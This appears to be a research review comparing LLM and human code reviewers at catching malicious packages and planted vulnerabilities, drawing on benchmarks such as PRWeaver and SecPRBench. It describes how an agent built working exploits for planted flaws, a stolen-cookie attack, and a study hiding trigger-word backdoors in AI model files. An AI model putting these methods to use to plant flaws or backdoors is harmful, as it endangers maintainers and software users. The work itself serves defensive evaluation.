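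The 0.48 figure probably understates how well the models recognised malicious code, since 92.2% of responses included at least one correct indicator. For one package, the human label listed a reverse shell (code that gives an attacker remote control) even though it was commented out and could not run. The model listed a live shell command instead, and the researchers thought its answer was better. In other cases, a model chose a closely related label, such as the one for a misspelled package name instead of the one for a name with extra words.

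A registry can remove a package without knowing everything it does, but a company that has already installed it needs to know which passwords to change. If a description leaves out most of the indicators, the company's engineers could investigate the wrong things.

A model may flag a heavily obfuscated file merely because it is obfuscated. That verdict is often correct, but it doesn't diagnose what the code does. Obfuscation can also lead a model to miss malicious code. One package in the CASHEWS test posed as a connector for Google Ads, and DeepSeek V4 Flash at first misidentified its scrambled code as a legitimate commercial library. After a preprocessor decoded the text, the same model reported that a licence-checking function sent system information and credentials to a fixed web address.

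Some code does something plainly harmful but may have a legitimate purpose. Zhao and colleagues scanned 120,000 GitHub repositories, chosen because their popularity looked artificial, and their system flagged 1,553. Manual review confirmed 564 as malicious. Another 487 were self-described tools for penetration testing, security research or malware collection. The remaining 502 were false alarms, many of them remote-administration or monitoring tools.

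### Does a bigger model help?

Across the 12 models whose size is public, Ryan and colleagues found a correlation of +0.43 between parameter count and the F1 score for indicators. The p-value was 0.16, so a correlation this large could easily arise by chance. They conclude that larger models do not perform better and advise practitioners to use small, cheap ones.

The data are too limited to support that conclusion. With 12 models, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.2 to +0.8, which includes a strong benefit from size. The comparison also mixes vendors and generations, and the best and worst models both have about 32 billion parameters. The correlation excludes GPT-4.1, which did best on the yes-or-no task, because OpenAI does not publish its size. No other proprietary model was tested, and the malicious packages were so short that a larger model had little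 opportunity to outperform a smaller one.

Comparisons within one model family are more informative, and they show small gains with size. On the yes-or-no task, Gemma 3 scored 0.40, 0.41 and 0.43 at 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS scored 0.61 at 20 billion and 0.67 at 120 billion. There were only ten malicious files, so these differences are weak evidence that larger models do better.

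Zhao and colleagues compared five better-known models inside MalTotal, their own detector. MalTotal looks for calls to sensitive functions, such as those that run commands or open network connections. It then traces backwards through the program to collect the code that affects each call, and sends only that code to the LLM. The table shows results for Python and JavaScript, which had by far the most samples.

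| Model | Python, detection rate | Python, precision | JavaScript, detection rate | JavaScript, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95.7% | 95.7% | 84.2% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 98.6% | 91.9% | 94.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 86.8% | 94.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.2% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 78.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.9% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 93.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro, the newest of the five models and Google's flagship when it came out in late 2025, had the lowest F1 score in all five languages tested, which also included Go, Java and PHP. It caught about as much malware as the other models but flagged more harmless code. One possible reason is that the prompt suits DeepSeek-V3 best, because the researchers built MalTotal around that model.

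The models may also have judged different samples. GPT-3.5's published detection rate for Java is 93.8%, which doesn't match any whole number of the 75 malicious Java repositories. So the ranking deserves little weight. Still, GPT-3.5, a very old model by now, caught 95.7% of the Python malware once other software had picked out the relevant code.

Stronger models may have little room to improve at detecting openly malicious packages. In the CASHEWS test, a flagship model could improve on GPT-5.6 Luna's detection rate by at most about seven percentage points. Roughly a third of Luna's misses were in the long files, which made up only 7% of the malicious files.

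### Long files

About 30% of the long files in that test exceeded the models' context windows (the maximum amount of text a model can process at once), and Noirot Ferrand and colleagues counted unread files as benign. Most of the errors on long files may therefore not have come from misreading the code. In June 2026 attackers compromised ai-sdk-ollama, an npm package with over 100,000 weekly downloads, and hid their code in a list of 1.3 million numbers, which produced a 4.5-megabyte file that many scanners would skip.

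The researchers' preprocessor decoded such files, removed code that seemed irrelevant and shortened long strings. If the result was still too long, they sent the model only the three most suspicious pieces. This preprocessing raised the three models' detection rates on long files to between 79% and 84%. The models still missed some malicious files because the malicious piece ranked fourth.

Truncating the code does not work well either. *LLM-Enhanced Hierarchical Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning for Malicious Python Package Detection* (2026) tested the open model Qwen3-14b, cutting off whatever code did not fit and keeping the files where malware is most often found. The model caught 91.5% of malicious packages with less than 5 kilobytes of Python code but 57.7% of larger ones. It caught 35.5% of packages of at least 700 kilobytes.

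These results are a reason to be careful with averages from malware collections, which contain many tiny throwaway packages. Some of the most damaging attacks add a little code to a large, trusted package, as in the litellm compromise of March 2026. A pull-request reviewer has an advantage with these attacks because the diff separates the new code from the old, but loses it if the change includes a huge generated file.

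### Simpler methods come close

Since most of this malware is repetitive, a detector may not need a language model. *MALGUARD* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) described each PyPI package by 132 features, mostly whether it used particular functions for tasks such as network access and running processes. The researchers trained conventional classifiers on 9,664 malicious and 10,000 benign packages. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, caught 98.0% of the malicious packages with 98.5% precision. GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 99.3% with 99.0% precision, but to save money the researchers tested it on only 600 packages. The samples are so different that a gap of about one point is close to a tie.

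Gao and colleagues then built MalGuard, which chooses its features automatically. It found 113 previously unknown malicious packages among 64,348 new uploads, and PyPI removed 109 of them. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on Python, MalGuard had an F1 score of 95.5%, and MalTotal with its language model had 96.3%.

GuardDog, an open-source scanner that uses hand-written rules, also did well in Guo and colleagues' comparison, catching 89.9% of the malicious npm packages with 97.0% precision. Two of its 22 rules, one for installation scripts and one for suspicious links, produced over 90% of its detections. GuardDog took 2.6 seconds per package, compared with 146 seconds for SocketAI.

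These methods become less effective on newer malware. When Gao and colleagues trained the random forest only on packages from 2021 and 2022, it caught 82.0% of malware from the same period and 52.1% of malware from 2024. They did not test GPT-3.5 this way. They say LLM-based detectors also need constant updating, but their evidence is EA4MP, which fine-tunes BERT, a much older kind of language model. A general-purpose LLM with a prompt might do better on newer malware.

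Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, which presents PyGuard, their detector for malicious PyPI packages. They extracted 304 behavioural patterns from malware and from harmless code that existing scanners had wrongly flagged. PyGuard checks a package's sequence of actions against these patterns. If the result is inconclusive, an LLM compares the code with similar known cases. The table shows detection rates on the main test set and on a set of more recent packages.

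| | Main test set | More recent packages |
|---|---|---|
| GuardDog | 94.4% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 98.4% | 78.8% |
| PyGuard with GPT-4.1 | 99.1% | 94.1% |

GPT-4.1 on its own therefore also did worse on newer malware, though its drop was smaller than GuardDog's. The drop was larger than the one Zhao and colleagues saw with MalTotal, which suggests that preparing the code or supplying known examples helps a model handle newer malware. PyGuard's near-perfect score on the main set may be somewhat inflated, because attackers often publish the same malicious code under many names, and a random split between the packages used for finding patterns and those used for testing can put copies in both.

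The added patterns mattered more than model size. On the main set, GPT-4.1 mini with the patterns classified 99.5% of packages correctly, compared with 96.7% for the full GPT-4.1 without them. The contrast was greatest after the researchers ran the test packages through an obfuscation tool. GPT-4.1 alone still caught 98.8% of the malicious packages, but it raised 637 false alarms on the 1,019 benign ones, compared with 25 for PyGuard.

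Detectors that read only a package's source code can't catch some attacks. Guo and colleagues examined the 19 malicious packages that PyGuard missed on the main set. Eight contained nothing harmful themselves but imported a malicious dependency, six fetched their harmful code from elsewhere when they ran, and five kept it in non-Python files.

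## How often do reviewers catch a planted flaw that looks like ordinary code?

LLM reviewers miss planted flaws much more often than openly malicious code. Six combinations of review tool and model caught between 42% and 79% of the flaws in Wang and colleagues' PRWeaver benchmark when each flaw was introduced in a single pull request. The combination that caught 42% used DeepSeek V4 Flash, which caught 88.5% of the malicious npm files in Noirot Ferrand and colleagues' test.

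Those two tests differ in setup as well as code. In the npm test, the model was asked directly how malicious a file was, whereas in PRWeaver it worked inside a general code-review tool. Some gap is still to be expected because a planted flaw may only loosen a rule, and the resulting code can look normal.

### Building the attacks

PRWeaver's 208 flaws are spread across ten open-source projects. Pretix, which sells event tickets, has 60 of them, and the web framework Django has 46. The others include the framework Flask, the content-management system Wagtail and django-allauth, which handles logins.

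For each project, an AI agent studied the code and proposed ways an attacker could make it unsafe. Each proposal had to specify what the attacker controls, how their input reaches the vulnerable code, which security rule the attack breaks, and what unauthorised result follows. The researchers discarded duplicates and any proposal whose result a program could not check, then ranked the rest by impact and practicality. The agent wrote the flawed code and an exploit for the highest-ranked proposals. The attacks fall into six groups: authorization, authentication, financial integrity, data exposure, unsafe input handling, and workflow disruption.

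An exploit here is a program that uses the altered application as an attacker would, then checks whether the attack succeeded. In the earlier invoice example, it would log in as one customer, request another customer's invoice and check whether the application returned it.

The researchers kept a flaw only if its exploit worked and the project's own tests still passed. If a flaw had broken those tests, the build system could have rejected the pull request before any reviewer read it.

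Two people checked the cases for plausibility. They could reject a case that had passed the automatic checks but could not reinstate one that had failed. The evidence that the flaws look like ordinary code is weaker than the evidence that they work, because it rests on the judgement of these two people, who knew they were looking at attacks. Wang and colleagues did not show the pull requests to unsuspecting maintainers.

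### What the reviewers caught

The LLM judge received the full review and a description of the planted flaw's impact, but not the name of the tool or model. It counted a detection if at least one finding correctly identified what the flaw lets an attacker do and linked it to a pull request that carried part of the attack. Reports of other problems did not count, even serious ones.

This standard is fairly strict because it excludes lucky catches. Chen and colleagues found that a reviewer can correctly block a change but misdiagnose the flaw. But the standard doesn't require the reviewer to block anything. A correct finding would count even if it were the last of 15 comments, so the share of attacks a team would stop could be lower than the detection rate.

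The table shows results for attacks in a single pull request. OpenCodeReview is an open-source review tool from Alibaba. The last column converts the published percentages into counts out of the 208 attacks.

| Review tool | Model | Detection rate | Attacks missed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 42% | 121 |
| OpenCodeReview | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% | 92 |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 69 |
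| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 44 |
| Copilot code review | GPT-5.4 mini | 64% | 75 |
| Copilot code review | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61% | 81 |

The best of these reviewers missed about one attack in five, even with the attacks in their simplest form. Detection fell when Wang and colleagues spread an attack over several changes and mixed it with genuine work.

The strongest reviewers available in late 2026 may well beat this test's best result of 79%, because none of the models tested is a flagship. Sonnet 4.6 comes from the middle of Anthropic's range, and the others are small, cheap models. Anthropic has since released Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5. Copilot customers may also get different results from those shown here, because GitHub does not let them choose the model.

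With 208 attacks, the 95% confidence interval around each rate is about six or seven points either way. That is narrow enough to distinguish the top of the table from the bottom, but not the two Copilot rows from each other. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because just over half of the attacks target Pretix or Django, and flaws in the same project may resemble each other.

The researchers ran each reviewer once on each attack, which is enough to estimate how often a single review succeeds, but not to tell whether the misses were due to chance or would happen every time. If Claude Code with Sonnet had a 79% chance of catching each attack, two independent reviews would catch about 96%. If it always missed the same 44 attacks, a second review would add nothing. The actual benefit of a second review is presumably somewhere in between.

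The results also cover a narrow range of software. Nearly all the attacks are in Python, and all ten projects are web applications or tools for building them. PRWeaver provides no evidence about memory errors in C libraries, which are very different from missing permission checks in web applications. It also reports no false-positive rate, so a reviewer that flagged every change could score well.

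### The "trust this browser" case

One of the misses involved trusted browsers. Many websites let a user mark a browser as trusted, then ask for less proof of identity when that browser returns. The site leaves a cookie in the browser and later checks the cookie against a fingerprint.

In the code that Wang and colleagues attacked, the fingerprint included the hash of the user's password, a scrambled version that a site stores instead of the password. Changing the password changes the hash, so the old cookie no longer matches. If someone steals the cookie, the user can therefore reset the password to stop the site from trusting the thief's browser. The cookie also expires after a set time.

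The attack removed the password hash from the fingerprint and extended the time tolerance, so a stolen cookie stayed valid after a password reset and beyond its intended expiry.

The reviewer described both edits correctly but called them deliberate trade-offs between security and usability, and it reported no security problem. Wang and colleagues counted this as a miss because the review never described what a thief could now do.

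The reviewer had therefore found the right lines and identified what each one did, but it missed the consequence. To find that, it had to work out why the fingerprint included the password hash, and what a password reset would mean for an attacker who already had a cookie. Showing it more of the repository, or pointing it to the relevant function, would not necessarily have helped.

The review also assumed a motive. As in the invoice example, the motive can't be determined from the code and wasn't needed for the review. Even maintainers who wanted the trade-off would want to know that a password reset no longer revokes trusted browsers. A better review would have reported this and left the decision to them.

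There is a reasonable case for the reviewer's restraint, because software projects often relax limits and a tool that reported every such change as a vulnerability would be tiresome to use. The reviewer needed to distinguish changes that make a protection more lenient from changes that defeat its purpose. Extending a time limit could do either, depending on the length of the extension. Removing the hash is harder to excuse, because access then no longer ends when the password changes.

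The harm from such a miss depends on how the review is used. A careful maintainer could learn from the description that the hash had been removed, and object. A hurried one would see two changes, both labelled as deliberate, and no warning. A system that merges any change with no security findings would merge the attack.

Wang and colleagues call the case representative but do not report how many misses were of this kind or which reviewer made this one. So it is unclear how many missed attacks a reviewer with better judgement would have caught, and how many required finding code the reviewer never looked at.

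### How well people do

Before companies used LLM reviewers, planted flaws had to get past human reviewers, and they often still have to. Controlled experiments suggest that developers miss many flaws, especially when nobody has asked them to think about security. Researchers planted the flaws in the two largest experiments here, but developers commonly introduce the same types of flaws by mistake.

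In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), 146 developers reviewed a Java change of about 140 lines that managed employees' holidays. Each developer received one of two versions at random. One version pasted a user's text straight into a database query, which allowed the user to alter the query by typing text into it (SQL injection). The other accepted a quantity without checking its range, so a user could benefit by entering a negative number. The change contained everything needed to spot either flaw.

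The instructions did not mention security. Of the 80 developers who received the SQL injection, 52 (65%) found it, but only 14 of the 66 who received the unchecked quantity (21%) found that flaw. The paper's text gives 18% for the second rate, but its counts give 21%. The two flaws have the same basic cause and much the same remedy, but SQL injection is a textbook attack with a recognisable appearance, while reviewers have to work out the danger of a negative quantity from what the program is for.

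The researchers then told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Thirteen more developers found the SQL injection and seven more found the unchecked quantity. Sixty of the 146 developers missed their flaw both times. Some of those given the unchecked quantity had instead settled on an ordinary bug that the researchers included as an attention check.

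Because the warning came after a first attempt, this experiment can't fully separate the effect of the warning from the effect of a second look. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) used separate groups. They gave 150 developers a 160-line Java change for registering users, with two flaws. The code used MD5, an outdated hashing algorithm that attackers can break, and it wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred.

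One group was only asked to review the code. A second group was also told that the researchers were interested in security problems and given a definition of a vulnerability. The table shows both groups' results alongside those from the 2021 experiment.

| Flaw | Security not mentioned | Security mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52/80 (65%) | 65/80 (81%), same people after the warning |
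| Unchecked quantity | 14/66 (21%) | 21/66 (32%), same people after the warning |
| Password in log file | 1/33 (3%) | 19/41 (46%), separate group |
| MD5 hashing | 7/33 (21%) | 25/41 (61%), separate group |

In the 2022 experiment, a sentence or two of instruction greatly improved detection. Two further groups got the same instruction plus a checklist, either a 22-item list or a seven-item list tailored to the change under review. Neither checklist significantly improved detection over the instruction alone, even though both covered the types of flaw in the code. With the longer list, 46% of reviewers found the logged password and 57% found the MD5 problem. With the shorter one, the rates were 46% and 68%.

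Across both flaws and all three groups given security instructions, the detection rate rose from 12% to 54%, or about four and a half times. Braz and colleagues say that instructed developers were eight times as likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

The developers' explanations are consistent with this. Among those who had no security instructions, developers who missed the logged password most often said they had concentrated on something else, such as the structure of the code, while those who missed the MD5 problem most often cited a lack of knowledge. Three said finding the MD5 problem wasn't their responsibility, and one of them assumed someone else would do a security assessment.

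These rates may underestimate how often reviewers catch flaws in real projects. The participants were volunteers who had never seen the code and had nothing at stake except a $5 donation to charity. A maintainer would know the program and have to deal with the consequences of missing a flaw. Specialists may also do much better, since two security engineers who tried the 2022 task during its preparation each found both flaws. But the changes were short and self-contained, and nobody had tried to hide the flaws. In a large pull request written to deceive, an ordinary developer might find even less.

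### When the flaw is meant to deceive

A small study comes closer to that situation. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) hid backdoors in the files that define two AI models. The backdoor makes the model misbehave when a chosen word appears in its input. The added code made up 1 to 1.5% of each file and matched the style of the surrounding code.

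Fourteen machine-learning practitioners, most of them PhD students, received a clean and a backdoored version of each of two files. They had 15 minutes to read all four versions and say which version of each file they preferred. No one raised a security concern. Eight preferred the backdoored version of one file and ten preferred the backdoored version of the other, for reasons such as coding style and apparent extra features.

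The researchers then told them there might be a backdoor, roughly described how it would behave, and gave them another five minutes. One person found the backdoor in one of the files, but nobody found the one in the other file, and several people marked harmless code as suspicious.

Briglia and colleagues rightly describe this as qualitative evidence. With only 14 participants, zero unprompted detections are compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. The task also differed from a real review. Participants chose between two versions of a file instead of deciding whether to merge a change, and five minutes is very little time to search four technical files for a backdoor. However, they had only the relevant files to read, which made the task easier than a real review. Still, the result suggests that a warning helps much less when the flaw is written to blend in than when it is a familiar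 mistake.

An older experiment on voting software, by Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner, gave its reviewers more help. The researchers had designed the program to be easy to verify, then deliberately added a bug. According to Wagner's account in Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013), they told reviewers that a marked region of 100 lines contained at least one bug. Reviewers also had design documents and could question the researchers, whom they were told to treat as untrusted adversaries. The researchers promised truthful answers only about things the reviewers could check for themselves.

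Wagner's account gives no detection rate, but it shows how much help researchers may give reviewers to make such a review feasible in limited time. Someone reviewing an ordinary pull request does not know that it contains a flaw, let alone which 100 lines to read. Yee and Wagner also chose a bug that would not show up in the test votes officials cast before an election, for much the same reason that PRWeaver's flaws have to pass each project's tests.

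The most realistic way to measure human detection would be to send planted flaws to maintainers who don't expect them. The 2021 "hypocrite commits" episode, which involved Linux developers without their consent, showed the ethical problem with doing this, and it doesn't provide a usable rate for how often maintainers catch such changes. Asking for consent in advance solves the ethical problem but alerts reviewers, which changed the results substantially in the 2022 experiment. As a compromise, maintainers could agree to a test at an unspecified time over the following year.

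### People and models have not faced the same test

No study seems to have given the same planted flaws to both people and current models. The human rates are not directly comparable with the PRWeaver rates, because the developers in the Braz experiments read short, self-contained changes, while the models in PRWeaver had to understand large projects. PRWeaver's flaws were also selected for their impact and may be more subtle than a use of MD5.

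Current models would very probably catch more of the flaws in the Braz experiments than the typical volunteer did. Those developers often missed flaws because they weren't thinking about security or didn't know that a practice was dangerous. Models' training data includes a great deal about SQL injection and MD5, and a review tool can tell them to look for security problems every time. The unchecked quantity would be a more interesting test, because a reviewer has to understand what the program is supposed to prevent to spot it.

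It is much less clear how a model would compare with an experienced security engineer who had a day to spend on a PRWeaver attack. A fair test would mix PRWeaver attacks with harmless pull requests and give them all to maintainers, security engineers and LLM reviewers with the same access to the repository. Researchers should apply the same standard of detection to everyone and record false alarms and the time each review took.

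Such a test would also show whether people and models miss the same flaws. For a team that uses both, this may matter more than which has the higher detection rate. Suppose a model catches 79% of attacks and a person catches 61%. Together they would catch about 92% if their misses were unrelated, but only 79% if the person found nothing that the model had missed. In the "trust this browser" case, a person could catch a flaw that a model misses, since a maintainer may know that the project never decided to let browsers stay trusted after a password reset.

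## How much more do stronger models catch than cheaper ones?

Stronger models catch more accidental vulnerabilities than cheaper ones from the same vendor. In SecPRBench, the most thorough test so far, Yang and colleagues found gaps of 15 to 21 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-6 sol caught 76.2% of the flaws, while the much cheaper GPT-6 luna caught 55.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 caught 74.0% and Claude Sonnet 5 caught 59.2%.

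Claude Code caught 79% of PRWeaver's planted flaws when running Sonnet 4.6, 12 points more than the 67% it caught with Haiku 4.5. For openly malicious packages, Ryan and colleagues found no clear benefit from larger models.

These averages are only a rough guide to choosing a reviewer, because the gap depends heavily on the flaw. The gap nearly disappears for flaws that most models can find and is very wide for the rest. It can also reverse. In a test at Airbnb, one of Anthropic's cheaper models did better than a more expensive one.

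### How the researchers built SecPRBench

All 265 cases come from software written in C, C++ or Rust. Of these, 61 come from the video library FFmpeg, 44 from Chrome's JavaScript engine V8 and 33 from the database SQLite. The rest come from OpenSSL, Firefox, curl, Redis, FreeType and Wasmtime. Developers fixed every flaw between January 2025 and June 2026. Yang and colleagues left out changes that touched more than 30 files or 2,000 lines, so the test doesn't cover very large pull requests.

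An AI agent worked backwards from each published fix to propose the change that had introduced the flaw. Such tracing is often wrong, so for most cases the researchers required that one program trigger the expected failure after the change, but not before it or after the fix. Unrelated crashes and failed builds did not count. If nobody had published such a program, an AI tool wrote one.

People judged the 48 cases that these checks could not settle. In one Firefox case, part of the browser could overwrite text while another part was reading it. Running the browser produced no error, so the researchers had to find the missing synchronisation by comparing the code with the fix. Seven of the 48 are failed repairs. In one, a SQLite developer added a size check that allowed for a 30-byte header when the code needed 46 bytes, so the program could still read past the end of its data.

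Each model reviewed each change once, with no project history or web access, and had up to an hour. OpenAI's three models ran in its Codex CLI and were told to limit findings to the changed files. The five models from other vendors ran in Claude Code and were told to report every plausible security failure, even if they could not give a complete exploit. Comparisons between OpenAI's models and the others therefore reflect the harness and prompt as well as the model. Comparisons within a vendor avoid this problem, although Opus ran at high reasoning effort and Sonnet at its default setting.

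### What the eight models caught

The last column divides each model's total cost by the number of flaws it found. All dollar figures rest on the researchers' nominal estimates.

| Model | Flaws found (of 265) | Detection rate | Cost per scan | Minutes per scan | Cost per flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 207 | 78.1% | $3.20 | 12.6 | $4.10 |
| GPT-6 sol | 202 | 76.2% | $0.60 | 3.3 | $0.79 |
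| GLM 5.3 | 198 | 74.7% | $4.99 | 20.8 | $6.68 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 | 74.0% | $0.44 | 1.4 | $0.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 | 59.2% | $0.83 | 5.5 | $1.40 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 148 | 55.8% | $0.74 | 2.7 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 luna | 147 | 55.5% | $0.02 | 2.7 | $0.04 |
| MiniMax M3 | 86 | 32.5% | $3.33 | 11.5 | $10.26 |

The top four models are statistically tied. Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 sol and GPT-6 luna are also tied with each other, about 15 to 20 points lower. MiniMax M3 is well behind all of them. Every difference between these groups is statistically significant (p < 0.001 after correction for the number of comparisons).

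Neither GPT-6 sol nor Opus 5.5 is its vendor's top model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page describes Astra as the company's most capable model, and OpenAI charges five times as much per token for it as for sol. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, compared with $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5. SecPRBench therefore measures how much more a vendor's mid-range model catches than its cheaper ones, but not how much more its top model would catch.

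A newer model generation can improve detection as much as a higher tier. In the same harness and at the same reasoning effort, GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 sol, missed, while GPT-5.6 sol found only four that GPT-6 sol missed. The detection rate rose most for integer overflows, where a number is too large for the space that holds it, from 45.5% with GPT-5.6 sol to 79.5% with GPT-6 sol. The small GPT-6 luna had almost exactly the same detection rate as GPT-5.6 sol, but cost 2 cents a scan instead of 74.

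The two open-weight models performed very differently. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 did as well as Opus but took about 15 times as long per scan. MiniMax M3 caught less than half as many flaws as GLM and returned an empty report for 53 of the changes. Age is unlikely to explain much of the gap, because M3 came out in June 2026, only two months before GLM 5.3. M3 may have been badly suited to Claude Code, but GLM and Grok did well in the same harness.

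### Easy and contested flaws

Yang and colleagues also sorted the flaws by difficulty. For each model, they counted how many of the other seven models had found each flaw. They called a flaw easy if six or seven had found it, and contested if one to three had.

| | Easy flaws | Contested flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol, GLM 5.3, Opus 5.5 | at least 90% | 48–57% |
| Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 sol, GPT-6 luna | at least 90% | 10–19% |
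| MiniMax M3 | below 90% | 5% |

The gap on easy flaws is small partly because a flaw counts as easy only if the cheaper models tend to find it. The contested flaws are more informative. The cheaper models rarely found these, and adding the four weaker models' results to those of the top four contributed only one more flaw. This suggests that the cheaper models are not good at finding kinds of flaws that the stronger ones miss.

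A small hobby test from May 2026 also found little difference on simple flaws. For *I spent a weekend benchmarking GitHub's hidden AI security reviewer*, the blogger dcairo put 14 textbook flaws back into Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable practice application, and ran each model four times. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 both caught 86% on average, although Sonnet cost three times as much. Opus 4.6 caught 13 of the 14 every time, at nine times Haiku's cost. The models had probably seen Juice Shop in training, which would make the flaws even easier to catch.

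In SecPRBench, models missed more flaws when they had to connect more code. Averaged over the eight models, the detection rate was 69.6% when one file was enough to explain the flaw and 38.5% when the explanation involved five or more. Detection also varied by type of flaw. Models caught 73.1% of memory-safety flaws, such as using memory after releasing it, but 51.5% of logic errors. This is likely because the rules of memory safety are the same in every program, while a logic error breaks a rule that may exist only in the program under review.

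The gap between tiers does not disappear for any type of flaw, however:

| Type of flaw (number of cases) | GPT-6 sol | GPT-6 luna | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety (125) | 82.4% | 68.8% | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| Logic error (86) | 67.4% | 44.2% | 61.6% | 44.2% |
| Integer overflow (44) | 79.5% | 45.5% | 68.2% | 63.6% |
| Concurrency (10) | 60.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% | 50.0% |

Easy and contested flaws occur within the same categories, and nobody can tell them apart before the review. A team therefore can't safely use the cheap model for memory errors and save the stronger one for logic errors.

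For malicious code, the contested flaws are probably the better guide, because an attacker can avoid the easy ones. Suppose an attacker tests flaws against GPT-6 luna and submits only those it misses. Luna missed 118 flaws in SecPRBench. GPT-6 sol found 55 more flaws than luna overall, so it must have found at least 55 of those 118, or 47%. By the same reasoning, Opus found at least 39 of the 108 flaws that Sonnet missed, or 36%. So a stronger reviewer would still stop many attacks tested only against a cheaper one. This advantage shrinks if the attacker also tests against the stronger model, which costs 60 cents a try.

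Misleading descriptions can widen the gap. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) found that such descriptions led weaker models to approve deliberately reintroduced vulnerabilities more often than the strongest models did.

### Most misses were wrong diagnoses

The eight models had 779 misses in total. In 68% of them, the model reported a different problem in a file that contained the flaw. In another 22% it opened the right file and reported nothing, and in 9% it reported problems only in other files. It failed to open the right file in fewer than 2%, which is unsurprising because the diff nearly always included that file.

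All eight models reported a problem in the right file when reviewing a nine-line change to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, but several misdiagnosed it. The change left a request pointing to text in a connection's memory, even after curl closed the connection and released that memory. Four models said the program never released the memory, and the three OpenAI models described the line as a logic bug. A developer who believed the four models would look for a missing release, when the real problem is that the release comes too early.

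Some of these misses may have been graded too harshly. GLM's report on the curl change noted that the request pointed to memory owned by the connection, but described this as a leak and a possible future hazard. The older judge, Sonnet 4.6, counted the report as a detection, and Opus 5.5 did not. The researchers agreed with Opus, but they did not recheck most of the reports in this category.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's models missed flaws in different ways. Sonnet had 39 more misses than Opus, and 37 of the difference came from reports that described the wrong problem. Luna had 55 more misses than sol, but about half of the difference (28) came from empty reports. Luna reported nothing on 42 of the flawed changes, and sol on 14. Prompting luna to report more might catch some of those flaws, but it might also produce more wrong diagnoses.

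For a developer who reads only the first finding in a report, a stronger model may be hardly better than a cheaper one. Yang and colleagues measured how often the first finding was the target flaw. The rate was 45–57% for sol versus 43–46% for luna, and 47–55% for Opus versus 41–48% for Sonnet. The rates are ranges because the judge did not always indicate which finding identified the flaw.

### What the extra detections cost

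GPT-6 sol costs about 30 times as much per scan as luna. Most of this comes from the price per token, which is 20 times as high, and some from luna's cost being rounded to the nearest cent. The extra money bought the following:

Extra cost = 265 × ($0.60 − $0.02) = $153.70

Extra flaws found = 202 − 147 = 55

Cost per extra flaw = $153.70 / 55 ≈ $2.80

That is very cheap for a vulnerability in a browser or an encryption library. But every change in SecPRBench contains a flaw, and in a real repository most changes don't. If b is the share of changes with a flaw of this kind, the cost becomes:

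Cost per extra flaw ≈ $2.80 / b

Each extra detection costs about $280 if one change in 100 is flawed, and about $2,800 if one in 1,000 is. Planted flaws are presumably much rarer than that in most projects, so a team that cared only about malicious code would pay far more per catch. But the same scan covers both planted and accidental flaws, and catching the accidental ones may be enough to justify the expense.

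The time engineers spend reviewing findings also adds to the cost. Sol reported 3.1 findings per flawed change and luna reported 1.6. If an engineer spends even a few minutes on each extra finding, that time costs more than the 58-cent difference in price between the two scans.

Among Anthropic's models, Opus 5.5 found 39 more flaws than Sonnet 5 and cost $0.39 less per scan, even though its price per token is twice as high. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* page lists Sonnet's price as $10 per million output tokens. Sonnet produced an average of 31,900 output tokens per scan and Opus 7,200, so the output cost about $0.32 per scan for Sonnet and $0.14 for Opus. The rest of the cost came from reading the code.

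The cost of a complete review is therefore a better comparison than token prices, which can be misleading. That comparison could also change quickly, because Anthropic now sells Sonnet 5.5 at the same token prices as Sonnet 5, and different effort settings could change how much either model writes.

### The ranking changed at Airbnb

The results of the Airbnb test are much less clear-cut. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri gave GPT-5.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 two tasks. The pull-request task used the 40 changes that had accidentally introduced flaws in the company's code. In the repository task, which had 49 cases, the model received a list of files to audit and the code as it stood just before the fix.

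For the pull-request task, the researchers started with the prompt from Airbnb's production reviewer, and for the repository task they started with a separate audit prompt. GPT-5.5 then read the records of missed flaws and suggested one round of improvements to each prompt. The table shows the detection rates before and after, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Pull requests, original prompt | Pull requests, revised prompt | Repository, original prompt | Repository, revised prompt |
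|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% (37.5–67.1) | 57.5% (42.2–71.5) | 61.2% (47.2–73.6) | 67.3% (53.4–78.8) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% (20.1–48.0) | 30.0% (18.1–45.4) | 71.4% (57.6–82.2) | 69.4% (55.5–80.5) |
| Opus 4.7 | 17.5% (8.7–32.0) | 17.5% (8.7–32.0) | 36.7% (24.7–50.7) | 44.9% (31.9–58.7) |

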